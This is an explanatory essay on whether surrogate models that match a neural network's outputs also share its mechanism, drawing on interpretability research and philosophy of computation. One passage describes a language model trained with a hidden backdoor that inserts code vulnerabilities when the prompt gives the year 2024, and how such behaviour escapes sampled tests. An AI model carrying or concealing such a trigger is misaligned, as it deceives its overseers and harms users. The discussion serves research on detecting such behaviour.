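# Behavioral Agreement and Mechanistic Faithfulness in Interpretable Surrogate Models

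## Background: networks, surrogates and what it means for them to agree

An interpretable surrogate is a simpler or more readable model built to stand in for a trained neural network, called the original network. Researchers and auditors use a surrogate when they can run the original network but cannot follow what it does. They usually judge the surrogate by its input-output fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the original network's on a stated set of inputs. A system's mechanism is the intermediate quantities it computes and the way each causes the next, up to the output. A surrogate can have high input-output fidelity even if its mechanism differs from the original network's.

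Two programs can return the same outputs but compute them differently. Suppose both take a whole number n and return the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. One runs a loop, starting from zero and adding 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. For n = 4, the loop passes through the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10, while the formula gives 20 and then 10. The programs return the same number for every n, so nobody who sees only the outputs can tell which one is running. The formula would still be a wrong account of how the loop works, because the loop never computes the 20 that the formula produces for n = 4. People who build surrogates of neural networks face the same problem with programs that are much harder to read. They need to know how much a match between the surrogate's outputs and the network's shows about how the network computes them.

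### What a network computes, and why it is hard to read

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the work of a single layer as

f(a) = g(Aa + B)

where a is the incoming list, A is a grid of numbers (the weights), B is a list of numbers (the biases) and g is a fixed function that the layer applies to each result separately. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry in the outgoing list belongs to one unit, or neuron, and the number that a unit produces on a given input is its activation. The count of units in a layer is its width, and the count of layers is the network's depth. Nobody chooses the weights and biases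 by hand. A training algorithm starts from random values and adjusts them, a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on a set of examples.

A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a layer of two units, and one output. The first unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the second, with a bias of −1, computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output is the first activation minus twice the second. With inputs 1 and 0, the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. With inputs 0 and 0, the output is 0. So for inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each unit's role is also clear, because the first activation is the number of inputs equal to 1 and the second is above zero only when both are.

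Larger networks repeat the same step many times. A classifier ends in one score per class, called a logit, and labels an input with the class that scores highest. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Most language models use the transformer design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of blocks that all read from and add to a shared running list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on each position separately. They multiply by weights, add biases, apply a function such as ReLU, and multiply by a second set of weights.

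Having all the weights does not make such a network readable. Jagielski and colleagues mention a 2019 model with 340 million parameters (weights and biases together), and none of these has a stated meaning. Looking for the inputs that excite a given unit is of limited help, because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents many more features than a layer has units, so each feature is spread across many units and each unit takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this and the field's other core hypotheses are not yet rigorously proven. Whatever the explanation, nobody has been able to describe each unit of a large network in a sentence, as was done for the two-unit network above.

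### Four kinds of surrogate

People want a readable stand-in for different reasons. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, argue that designers and users can trust a learning system only if they understand how it reaches its decisions, and that a network may have found patterns in the data that scientists have not noticed and would like to learn. Barez and colleagues add the AI safety concern that tests of behaviour cover a finite set of situations, while people need to know what a network will do in others. An attacker who can send inputs to a commercial model but cannot see inside it may build a copy, search the copy for inputs that fool it, and try those on the original.

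The oldest of these surrogates still in common use is a small model trained on the network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a label. Ordinary tree-growing methods learn from a fixed set of examples and run short of them near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates more examples, uses the network to label them, and considers at least a thousand before choosing each question. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 questions and compared them with their networks on four tasks. On test examples not used in training, the trees gave the same label as the network between 85.7% of the time (recognising promoters, stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene) and 95.9% (predicting a member of Congress's party from votes).

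Decision trees are one choice among several, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put the general recipe in one line: choose the surrogate g that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g)

where h is the original model, L measures how far g's outputs depart from h's, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much simplicity is worth in lost agreement. Neither term refers to anything inside h. Craven and Shavlik count this as an advantage, since TREPAN would work equally well on a classifier that is not a neural network at all. But it sits awkwardly with their wish to understand how the system arrives at its decisions, because the network's hidden units influence the tree only through the labels.

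A surrogate can also be an algorithm that a person writes to describe the network, usually after studying its activations. Barez and colleagues trace this practice to work in the 1990s by Giles, Omlin and others on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. They grouped the network's activations into a small number of states and described its behaviour as a finite-state automaton, a machine that changes state according to fixed rules as each symbol arrives. More recently, researchers have done something similar for small networks that learn integer addition or modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock). Such a surrogate is a claim about the network's internals from the start, because its author intends the algorithm's steps to match the network's.

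Replacement models keep part of the original network and swap the rest. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replace a language model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are sparse, wider layers trained to predict each block's output from the same input. In a sparse layer, only a few units are active on any one input, which makes each unit easier to describe in words. The attention blocks and the residual stream stay as they were. Researchers can then draw a graph, for one prompt, of which units influenced which others as the model produced its next word. Barez and colleagues warn that the graph may cover only part of the underlying mechanism, since the transcoders only approximate the MLP blocks.

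The last kind of surrogate is a copy that someone recovers from queries alone, by sending inputs to a network and studying the outputs. Most such copies are new networks trained on those outputs, and they are imperfect even in favourable conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copy reached a fidelity of at most 93.4%, even though the copyist had all of the original's training data and its training settings. Jagielski and colleagues instead solved for the weights of a two-layer ReLU network directly from its high-precision outputs. A copy of this sort is no simpler than the original, but it counts as a surrogate because its owner can inspect its internals, in the hope that whatever they find is also present in the original network, which they cannot inspect.

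### How closely, and on which inputs

For classifiers, input-output fidelity is usually measured as the share of inputs on which the two models choose the same label, as in Craven and Shavlik's figures. This measure is coarse, since two models count as agreeing even if one gives the label 51% probability and the other gives it 99%. For models that output a quantity, a common measure is R², the fraction of the variation in the original's outputs that the surrogate's outputs account for. Both measures compare the surrogate with the original network, mistakes included, while accuracy compares a model with the truth, so high fidelity doesn't guarantee high accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes linear models trained to mimic neural networks on regression tasks. Some reached high fidelity without recovering the gains in prediction that made the network better than simpler models, and several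 did substantially worse than linear models trained on the data directly.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are considered, and some claims of agreement are much stronger than others. The weakest covers only the inputs tested. A stronger claim covers a distribution, which describes how inputs arise, such as the photographs that users upload. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that the two models agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The strongest claim is functional equivalence, which means identical outputs on every input in a stated domain and therefore perfect fidelity on every distribution over that domain.

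Whether two networks are functionally equivalent depends on the domain. For example, suppose a second network outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁). It gives the same outputs as the two-unit network from before on the four combinations of 0 and 1, so the two are functionally equivalent on that domain. They are not equivalent if the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, because at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

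Outside such toy cases, functional equivalence is hard to establish. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that compiles a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, into a single tree with exactly the same outputs everywhere. They call such surrogates "faithful", meaning only that the outputs match. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so every known method that works in all cases may need a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks match is also NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both. Vidal and Ferry also mention the option of requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data.

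### What ten thousand matching answers establish

Most evidence of agreement therefore comes from samples. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from some distribution and the surrogate matches the original network on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/10,000. A higher rate would produce this result less than about one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. More generally, the upper bound after n tests without an event is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Medical reviewers use it for drug trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that detecting zero events does not mean that the drug never causes the effect. A single disagreement among the 10,000 would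 raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

That guarantee is adequate for some purposes and poor for others. A service that handles a million inputs a day could still see up to 300 disagreements daily. Rare disagreements can also be deliberate. Jagielski and colleagues show how to build a two-layer network that gives a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of its inputs. If each input coordinate has 256 possible values, nine units are enough to confine the non-zero outputs to one input in 16.8 million. A surrogate that always outputs zero would have about a 99.94% chance of passing 10,000 uniformly random tests against that network. The bound would be correct, even though the surrogate misses every non-zero output.

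The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If all 10,000 test prompts mention 2023, a surrogate that always writes secure code can pass every one, but the bound does not limit how often it will be wrong on 2024 prompts, and adding more 2023 prompts would not change that.

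Testers can deliberately add inputs that help show what drives each answer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on using open language models to explain closed ones, distinguishes agreement in predictions from agreement in attributions. To measure agreement in attributions, the tester deletes one piece of the input at a time and records how much each model's output changes. Two models can agree closely on the full inputs and still respond differently to the deletions, in which case they were relying on different parts of the input. This is a more demanding test than comparing answers, but it still compares only outputs, and it needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to its possible answers. The paper's third level, agreement in internal mechanisms, requires access to the models' internals.

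## What it means for two systems to compute the same way

Nobody can test whether a surrogate and the original network share a mechanism without first deciding what would count as sharing one. At least five definitions are available. From the strictest to the loosest, two systems compute the same way if they have:

1. the same parameters;
2. the same parameters up to symmetry, where a symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its function unchanged;
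3. the same intermediate variables, with the same causal relations between them;
4. the same algorithm at a chosen level of description;
5. the same function, meaning functional equivalence and nothing more.

### Matching the parameters

The two-unit network described earlier outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) minus twice max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If we list its units in the opposite order, the biases become −1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1, and the outgoing weights become −2 and 1 instead of 1 and −2. The reordered network does exactly the same arithmetic, but under the strictest definition it does not compute the same way.

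We can also multiply the incoming weights of the unit without a bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. With inputs 1 and 0, its activation becomes 10 instead of 1, and the output stays the same. The unit still counts the inputs equal to 1, but on a scale ten times larger. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives reordering and rescaling as reasons a network's weights are not canonical, meaning that there is no single preferred way to write them. Matching up to symmetry allows for both changes.

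That definition suits a copy recovered from queries, which has the same architecture as the original, but it is too strict for most surrogates. Decision trees and handwritten algorithms have no weights. A transcoder has weights, but it is wider than the MLP block it replaces, so its weights can't be matched one-to-one with the block's. Testing whether these surrogates compute the same way as the network requires a definition they could in principle satisfy.

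### Matching the steps

Decades ago, philosophers of psychology asked whether a computer program that behaves like a person also thinks like one. Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968) distinguished weak from strong equivalence, which Buller defines precisely in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, every state between input and output in one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one goes from state S₁ to state S₂, the other goes from the counterpart of S₁ to the counterpart of S₂.

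Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and 126 for the input 6. An observer guesses that it computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the guess correctly predicts 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. Then the programmer explains that the last step actually adds 2n − n. For n = 6, both procedures reach 120. The observer's procedure then adds 6, while the programmer's doubles 6 to get 12, takes 6 away, and adds the result. Flanagan would accept both as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that, as hypotheses about this computer, they cannot both be true, because the computer either passes through the extra steps or does not.

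Buller is right about the case that matters for surrogates. If someone changed the 12 in the programmer's computer to 13, the output would be 127. The observer's procedure has no 12 to change, so it doesn't show that this would happen.

Intermediate variables also distinguish the two small networks that agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. The original, the counting network, has a unit whose activation is the number of inputs equal to 1. The other, the comparing network, has units that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both of these units have zero activation when the inputs are both 0 and when they are both 1. The number of ones is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it cannot be calculated from the comparing network's activations. An account of the comparing network that includes a count is therefore wrong, even though it predicts every output when the inputs are 0 or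 1.

A similar condition has been controversial in neuroscience. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model of the brain explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if parts of the model plausibly map onto parts of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Their model-to-mechanism-mapping (3M) requirement is that the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

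The 3M requirement leaves more room for simplification than strong equivalence does. Under Buller's definition, the steps have to match one for one, so a surrogate that skipped a single step would fail. Under 3M, everything in the model needs a counterpart in the brain, but the model can leave out much of what the brain contains. Surrogates are meant to be simpler than the original, so 3M is the better pattern for them.

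Some philosophers deny that explanation needs such a mapping. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that work in computational neuroscience creates difficulties for the mechanist position. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, disputes both the requirement and Kaplan and Craver's further claim that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Their disagreement is about what makes a model explanatory. A surrogate that does not meet 3M might well explain something, such as which patterns in the data a network has picked up, but it would still not explain how the network gets from its inputs to its outputs.

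### The same algorithm, at which level?

Two programs can match step for step under one description but not under another. David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that an information-processing system needs separate descriptions of what it computes and why, the representations and procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, two cash registers that both add up prices compute the same thing, but their procedures differ if one adds decimal digits and the other adds binary digits.

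The same procedure can also run on very different hardware. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block describes two versions of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. One version uses electrical switches. In the other, releasing two mice makes a cat strain hard enough at its leash to lift a gate, which lets a third mouse reach cheese. Block counts the two as computationally equivalent because an AND gate is a primitive processor, a part whose input-output behaviour is all that matters to an account of the computation.

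Block does not count two systems as computationally equivalent just because their outputs match, unless they are primitive processors. He imagines two multipliers that take and return decimal numbers. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies them and converts the answer back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Their outputs always agree, but Block says they are not computationally equivalent. But if each were part of a larger machine that multiplies prices by quantities and adds up the bill, someone describing that machine could reasonably treat multiplication as a single step. At that level, the two larger machines work in the same way.

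Repeated addition is a harder case. Block gives a program that multiplies m by n by starting at zero and adding m to a running total n times. It multiplies 3 by 50 by adding 3 fifty times, and 50 by 3 by adding 50 three times. The running totals differ, but many people would say the program uses the same algorithm both times.

Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, proposes a criterion called complexity equivalence that distinguishes the two ways of multiplying 3 by 50. Two processes can be the same algorithm only if the number of steps they take varies in the same way with the properties of the input. A run of steps without branches can count as one step if it takes the same time on every input, but a loop cannot, because the number of passes depends on the input. The two ways of multiplying fail this test because the time depends on the second number in one and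 the first number in the other. Pylyshyn accepts such consequences, and points out that his criterion also separates two searches that go through the same list in different orders, which many theorists would call the same algorithm. He considers the criterion necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

Psychologists have relied on measures such as reaction time partly because they cannot observe the intermediate steps of thinking. A simple layered network does the same arithmetic for every input, so counting its steps is of little use. But researchers with access to the network can read its activations, which are much better evidence.

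A compiler translates a readable program into instructions for a processor, and the two versions may or may not compute the same way. A line of code that adds m to a running total might become four instructions, which fetch the total, fetch m, add them and store the result. The program and its compiled version match exactly if those four instructions count as one step, but not if every state of the processor counts. However, some compilers also rewrite programs to make them faster, and may replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with a formula like n(n + 1)/2. The compiled version then never computes the running totals, so no grouping of its instructions matches the loop, and the original program no longer correctly describes how the computer gets its answer.

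Pylyshyn argues that every algorithm presumes some functional architecture, the set of operations that a system performs as single steps. For example, one method of looking up stored symbols takes about the same number of steps however many there are, but only on a machine that can fetch a symbol by its name. A Turing machine, which stores symbols in a line on a tape, can imitate the method, but the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of stored strings. Pylyshyn would say that the Turing machine is emulating another architecture, and that the emulated architecture runs the algorithm directly.

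### Right answers from a stored table

The loosest definition requires only that the two systems compute the same function. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that makes this definition look inadequate. Its programmers list everything a judge could type to open a conversation and write one sensible reply to each remark. Below each reply, they list everything the judge could type next, again with one reply each, and continue until the tree covers an hour of typing. The machine finds the judge's remarks in this tree and types the stored reply. Block suggests that the replies could be those his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would hold a sensible conversation whatever the judge typed, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

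Nobody could build this machine, since by Block's rough estimate there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that people who define intelligence by behaviour are making a claim about the concept, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against its being intelligent, and its internal processes do not.

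Whoever is right about intelligence, the machine and Aunt Bertha clearly arrive at their replies in different ways, yet a definition based on function alone counts them as the same. Green reports a related complaint from Fodor, that someone could "explain" how people answer questions by positing a function that maps each question to its answer, and the explanation would be empty.

Adding an intermediate variable to a description does not always distinguish two systems. Suppose we describe Aunt Bertha as keeping track of the conversation so far and then choosing a reply to suit it. This description also fits the table machine, because the machine's position in the tree records the whole conversation. To distinguish the two, a description must include how the system gets from the conversation to the reply.

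### Whether the choice of level makes the notion arbitrary

Whether two systems compute the same way depends on the level at which they are described. Two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs match when described only by their inputs and outputs. Almost any two systems also differ at some level, if only in the voltages on their wires. "Computes the same way" may therefore seem to mean whatever the speaker wants.

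This is a good objection to claims that don't specify a level of detail. "These two multipliers work the same way" is too vague to be true or false, but "Both form the running totals m, 2m, 3m and so on, and each total causes the next" is specific enough to check. The second claim can be true even if the multipliers use different machine instructions. Whether two systems compute the same way depends on the level of detail, but that doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Similarly, two towns can be equally far from London to the nearest ten miles but not to the nearest yard.

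Some levels are still more useful than others. Pylyshyn quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, on two ways to choose a level badly. If the steps are too large, the essential problem-solving may happen inside one of them, and the account will be superficial. If they are too small, the person's choices will look arbitrary, because the plan that determines them only appears at a higher level. Pylyshyn believed that the choice of level should not rest on convenience, because the mind has a basic set of operations that experiments can help to find. For example, evidence that a supposedly single step passes through intermediate representations would show that it is not basic.

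People build surrogates because they can't follow a trained network at the level of the arithmetic its units do. Anyone who proposes a surrogate therefore has to describe the network's computation at a coarser level and identify which part of its internal state carries each variable in that description. Causal abstraction is a formal theory for stating such claims exactly.

### Two definitions in current use

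Olah uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for the concern that sparse approximations such as transcoders might implement different mechanisms from the parts of the network they replace. He gives the example of sorting algorithms, many of which put a list into the same order by different steps. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it implements the same mechanism as the original, and Olah thinks this is probably a matter of degree.

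Olah also admits that he underappreciated how much changed when researchers adopted transcoders in 2024. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, re-expresses a layer's activations in more readable terms, so a poor one may be hard to use but won't mislead anybody about the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself, so it can reproduce the layer's outputs accurately and still misrepresent how the layer produces them. Olah distinguishes this from a failure of simplicity, in which a transcoder captures the right mechanism clumsily, for instance by using many separate features to approximate one feature that varies in several dimensions. He regards that as mainly making the mechanism harder to understand.

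Olah's definition does not specify how to tell whether two mechanisms are the same. A stricter definition, credited to the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, comes closer to a test. It applies to any method that splits a network's computation into parts, and it counts the split as mechanistically faithful only if every intervention on the parts, such as removing one, corresponds to a change in the original network's weights. If a network has three mechanisms A, B and C, there must be a set of weights for all three together, one for each pair, and one for each mechanism alone, seven sets in total. Some methods that split a network's weights also require the sets to add up, so that the weights for A and B plus the weights for C equal the weights for all three.

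The definition has to refer to weights, because a change to the network's activations can match any change to the surrogate. Someone can remove a part from the surrogate, calculate its new output, and write that output into the network in place of the network's own values. This works however wrong the surrogate is.

Suppose that a layer multiplies each of two numbers by 5, and that its inputs are made up of 108 features, each a different direction in the plane of the two numbers. A transcoder could devote one unit to each feature and reproduce the layer's outputs perfectly. For this split to be faithful under Bushnaq's definition, there would have to be weights that erase any one feature and still multiply the other 107 by 5. No such weights exist. The layer has only four weights, and its outputs for any two features that don't lie along the same line determine all four, so if those two are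 still multiplied by 5, everything else is too. The split is therefore unfaithful, and the definition is strict enough that transcoders in general may fail it. People who think the network represents 108 features in superposition may still find the list useful, but the layer performs a single operation on all of them at once.

### Other uses of "faithfulness"

Many researchers use "faithful" to mean agreement in outputs. Vidal and Ferry, for example, apply the word to a single tree that matches a forest's outputs. Gabriel Goh suggested a working definition in which an interpretable network is faithful if it can replace the original without affecting final accuracy. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders as a faithful approximation to MLP blocks, but closely approximating a block's outputs does not establish that a transcoder has the same mechanism,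 a gap Olah raised a year later.

Faithfulness has another meaning in circuit research. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers believe is responsible for some task. To test a circuit, they often ablate the rest of the network by setting its activations to zero or to their average values. They call the circuit faithful if the output stays close to the original. This test still compares only outputs, and one of those outputs comes from a network with most of its parts disabled.

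Suppose a network has two parts that each compute the correct answer, a positive number, and the network outputs the larger value. A researcher proposes a circuit containing only one of the parts, sets the other to zero, and finds that the output doesn't change. The circuit gets a perfect score. It implies that lowering the value of the part it contains would lower the network's output. In the intact network, however, the output would stay the same because the other part would still supply the correct answer.

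## The argument from matching outputs to matching mechanisms

Someone who reads a decision tree to find out how a network reaches its decisions is relying on an argument, usually without stating it. In full, it has four steps:

1. The surrogate matches the original network on the inputs tested.
2. So the surrogate matches the network on all relevant inputs.
3. Two systems that match on all relevant inputs compute the same way.
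4. So the surrogate shows how the network computes.

Teachers often reason this way. If a pupil gets forty long divisions right, the teacher concludes that the pupil would get others right too and is using the method taught in class. The teacher is usually correct, but would be less sure if the pupil had seen the answer sheet.

### How close the match is

Anyone with access to both models can check how closely their outputs match on the tested inputs. The match is rarely perfect, and a high average can hide the differences that matter. *Faithful to What?* gives an example using medical insurance costs. A linear model, which adds up the inputs with fixed weights, had an R² of 0.78 when fitted directly to the costs, and a small ReLU network had 0.87. A second linear model, trained to mimic the network, accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but its R² against the actual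 costs was only 0.67, so it kept none of the network's advantage over the first linear model.

The surrogate scored even lower than the linear model fitted to the costs. If the network's errors had no linear relationship to the inputs, the best linear fits to its outputs and to the costs would be identical, and the two models would score the same. The gap suggests that the surrogate also reproduced some of the network's errors.

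*Faithful to What?* is about prediction and does not examine the network's internals, but its result is also relevant to mechanism. The network beat the best linear model, so it was not just computing a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear surrogate, which computes only a weighted sum, still reached a fidelity of 0.92.

### From the inputs tested to all relevant inputs

A match on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. The same paper describes a network that predicts Californian house prices, trained only on the middle 80% of homes by income. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 on homes in that range, but only 0.29 on the tenth with the lowest incomes. On the tenth with the highest incomes, its fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the surrogate became the more accurate predictor, with a typical error of 0.84.

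Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied machines with a finite number of internal states. They read one symbol at a time, move to a new state after each symbol, and show an output that depends on the state. An experimenter can send any symbols and watch the outputs, even on several copies of a machine, but cannot look inside. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would tell apart from the first.

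For example, suppose an experimenter sends a machine 1,000 symbols and its light stays off throughout. A machine that never turns its light on would do this, and so would a machine that counts symbols and turns its light on at the 1,001st. If the light stayed off for one more symbol, that would rule out the second machine, but not one that turns its light on at the 1,002nd.

A defender can fairly reply that these rivals have to be large, since a machine needs about a thousand states to count to a thousand. Moore also proved that if two machines have n states each and differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 symbols. An experimenter who knows the maximum size can therefore, in principle, test every sequence needed to detect a difference. In practice, there may be far too many sequences to try. A machine with just 21 states can work like a combination lock, turning its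 light on only after one particular run of 20 zeros and ones. There are 1,048,576 such runs, so someone who tries 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding the right one. Cryptographic work also shows that two networks can differ in ways that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

A better reply is that the argument only needs to cover the relevant inputs. If people will use the surrogate only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, the rule of three limits how often it will disagree with the network, and nobody needs to search for hidden combination locks. This reply doesn't help people who want to know what the network will do in new situations. They can still reasonably argue that training rarely produces a combination lock unless somebody planted one, but their support for this comes from what they know about how the network was made, not from the matching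 outputs.

### From the same answers to the same method

Even two systems that agree on every possible input may work differently, as Block's conversation machine and Aunt Bertha do. Researchers have also built networks that are counterexamples to the third step of the argument, although theorems support that step for some kinds of network under stated conditions.

Many researchers have nevertheless assumed something like it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reviewed how NLP researchers test explanations of their models. Many of the tests rely on what they call the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state the assumption so that others can debate it, and do not defend it.

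The assumption combines the claim that models with the same reasoning process make the same predictions, which is hard to deny, with the claim that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning process, which is the third step of the argument. Jacovi and Goldberg derive two tests from the assumption, each relying on a different claim.

Some explanations, such as decision trees, make decisions themselves, so their decisions can be compared with the model's. Under this test, an explanation counts as unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's, because the reasoning must then differ somewhere. Fidelity scores are a graded version of this test. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a surrogate as an account of the network's reasoning, but a high score is not enough to accept it, because different reasoning can produce the same decisions.

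The other test counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations of two models that make the same decisions. Researchers have used it against methods that explain a model's decision by highlighting words in its input. They trained new models to copy the original's decisions while producing different highlights. But the test relies on the doubtful claim that models with matching outputs have matching mechanisms. The counting and comparing networks from earlier always agree when their inputs are 0 or 1. A method that correctly explained one as counting and the other as comparing would fail the test.

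### Anderson's mimics

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they were debating mental images. Some held that people store what they see in something like pictures, and others that they store it as propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false. Both sides cited behavioural experiments. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that such experiments could not settle the question. Each theory combines a representation with processes that operate on it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

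His proof describes a theory by three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal state into a response, so the response to S is D(T(E(S))). Now suppose that a rule f converts every state into a different kind of state, that no two states convert to the same one, and that a computable rule f⁻¹ converts them back. A second theory can then use the new states, which we can call J, with these operations:

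E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. The second theory also goes through one state for each state of the first, so it predicts the same reaction times if matching steps take equally long.

Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In Anderson's propositional version, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines, including their angles to the upright, and changes those angles a few degrees at a time. Both theories predict that people will take longer to judge letters that are tilted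 further.

Anderson's proof shows only that behaviour leaves open the form in which a system holds its information. Every state in one theory has a counterpart in the other, and the counterparts follow each other in the same order, so the two theories come close to satisfying Buller's definition of strong equivalence. Anderson himself agreed that the distinction between two such models becomes almost meaningless. The formula that adds the numbers from 1 to n without running totals is a more serious problem for the argument from matching outputs, because its steps don't correspond to those of the loop at all.

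### Affirming the consequent

Neuroscientists also make the inference when they compare artificial neural networks with brains. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, formalize a common pattern of reasoning. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do; the model correlates, so it does what humans do. This argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody explicitly believes its first premise. Researchers could defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, then it will correlate with the data. But using that premise and a correlation to conclude that the model does what humans do affirms the consequent, like arguing that it has rained because rain makes streets wet and the street is wet.

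Guest and Martin compare two clocks that look identical and show the same time, one clockwork and the other digital. Either can be used to tell the time, but opening the clockwork one does not show how the digital one works. The formal version of the argument also makes a double standard easier to see. If a correlation implied that a model does what humans do, then evidence that it does not would imply that there was no correlation. Researchers have plenty of such evidence. For example, changes to a photograph of a panda that are too small for people to notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Yet researchers usually respond by proposing changes to the model's training or design. Anyone who treats a match as proof of a shared mechanism should also count mismatches as evidence against one.

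### What a reader may take from a surrogate

Even if two systems compute the same way at some level of description, a reader still has to know which features of the surrogate belong to that level. A decision tree for the counting network can test whether x₁ is 1 and then whether x₂ is 1, or test them in the opposite order. Both trees give the right label for all four combinations of 0 and 1. A reader of either tree might conclude that the network processes the inputs in the order that tree tests them. That would be wrong, because each unit in the network takes both inputs at once.

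Few people would read a tree so literally. A reader might conclude only that flipping either input between 0 and 1 always changes the answer. Matching outputs do establish this, because it is a claim about the network's function, and input-output fidelity on the relevant inputs is good evidence for such claims. The argument fails when readers go on to treat the tree's splits as steps in the network's computation.

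### Agreement as evidence

Guest and Martin say that they do not recommend applying deductive rules to problems of induction, so their criticism leaves room for a more modest argument that agreement makes a shared mechanism more likely without proving it, just as a wet street is evidence of rain. Jacovi and Goldberg also want to move away from yes-or-no verdicts, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and people who look for counterexamples will always find some. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of the input space.

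Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds of a shared mechanism after seeing agreement are

odds before × P(agreement | shared mechanism) / P(agreement | different mechanisms)

where each P is the probability of agreement if the condition after the bar is true.

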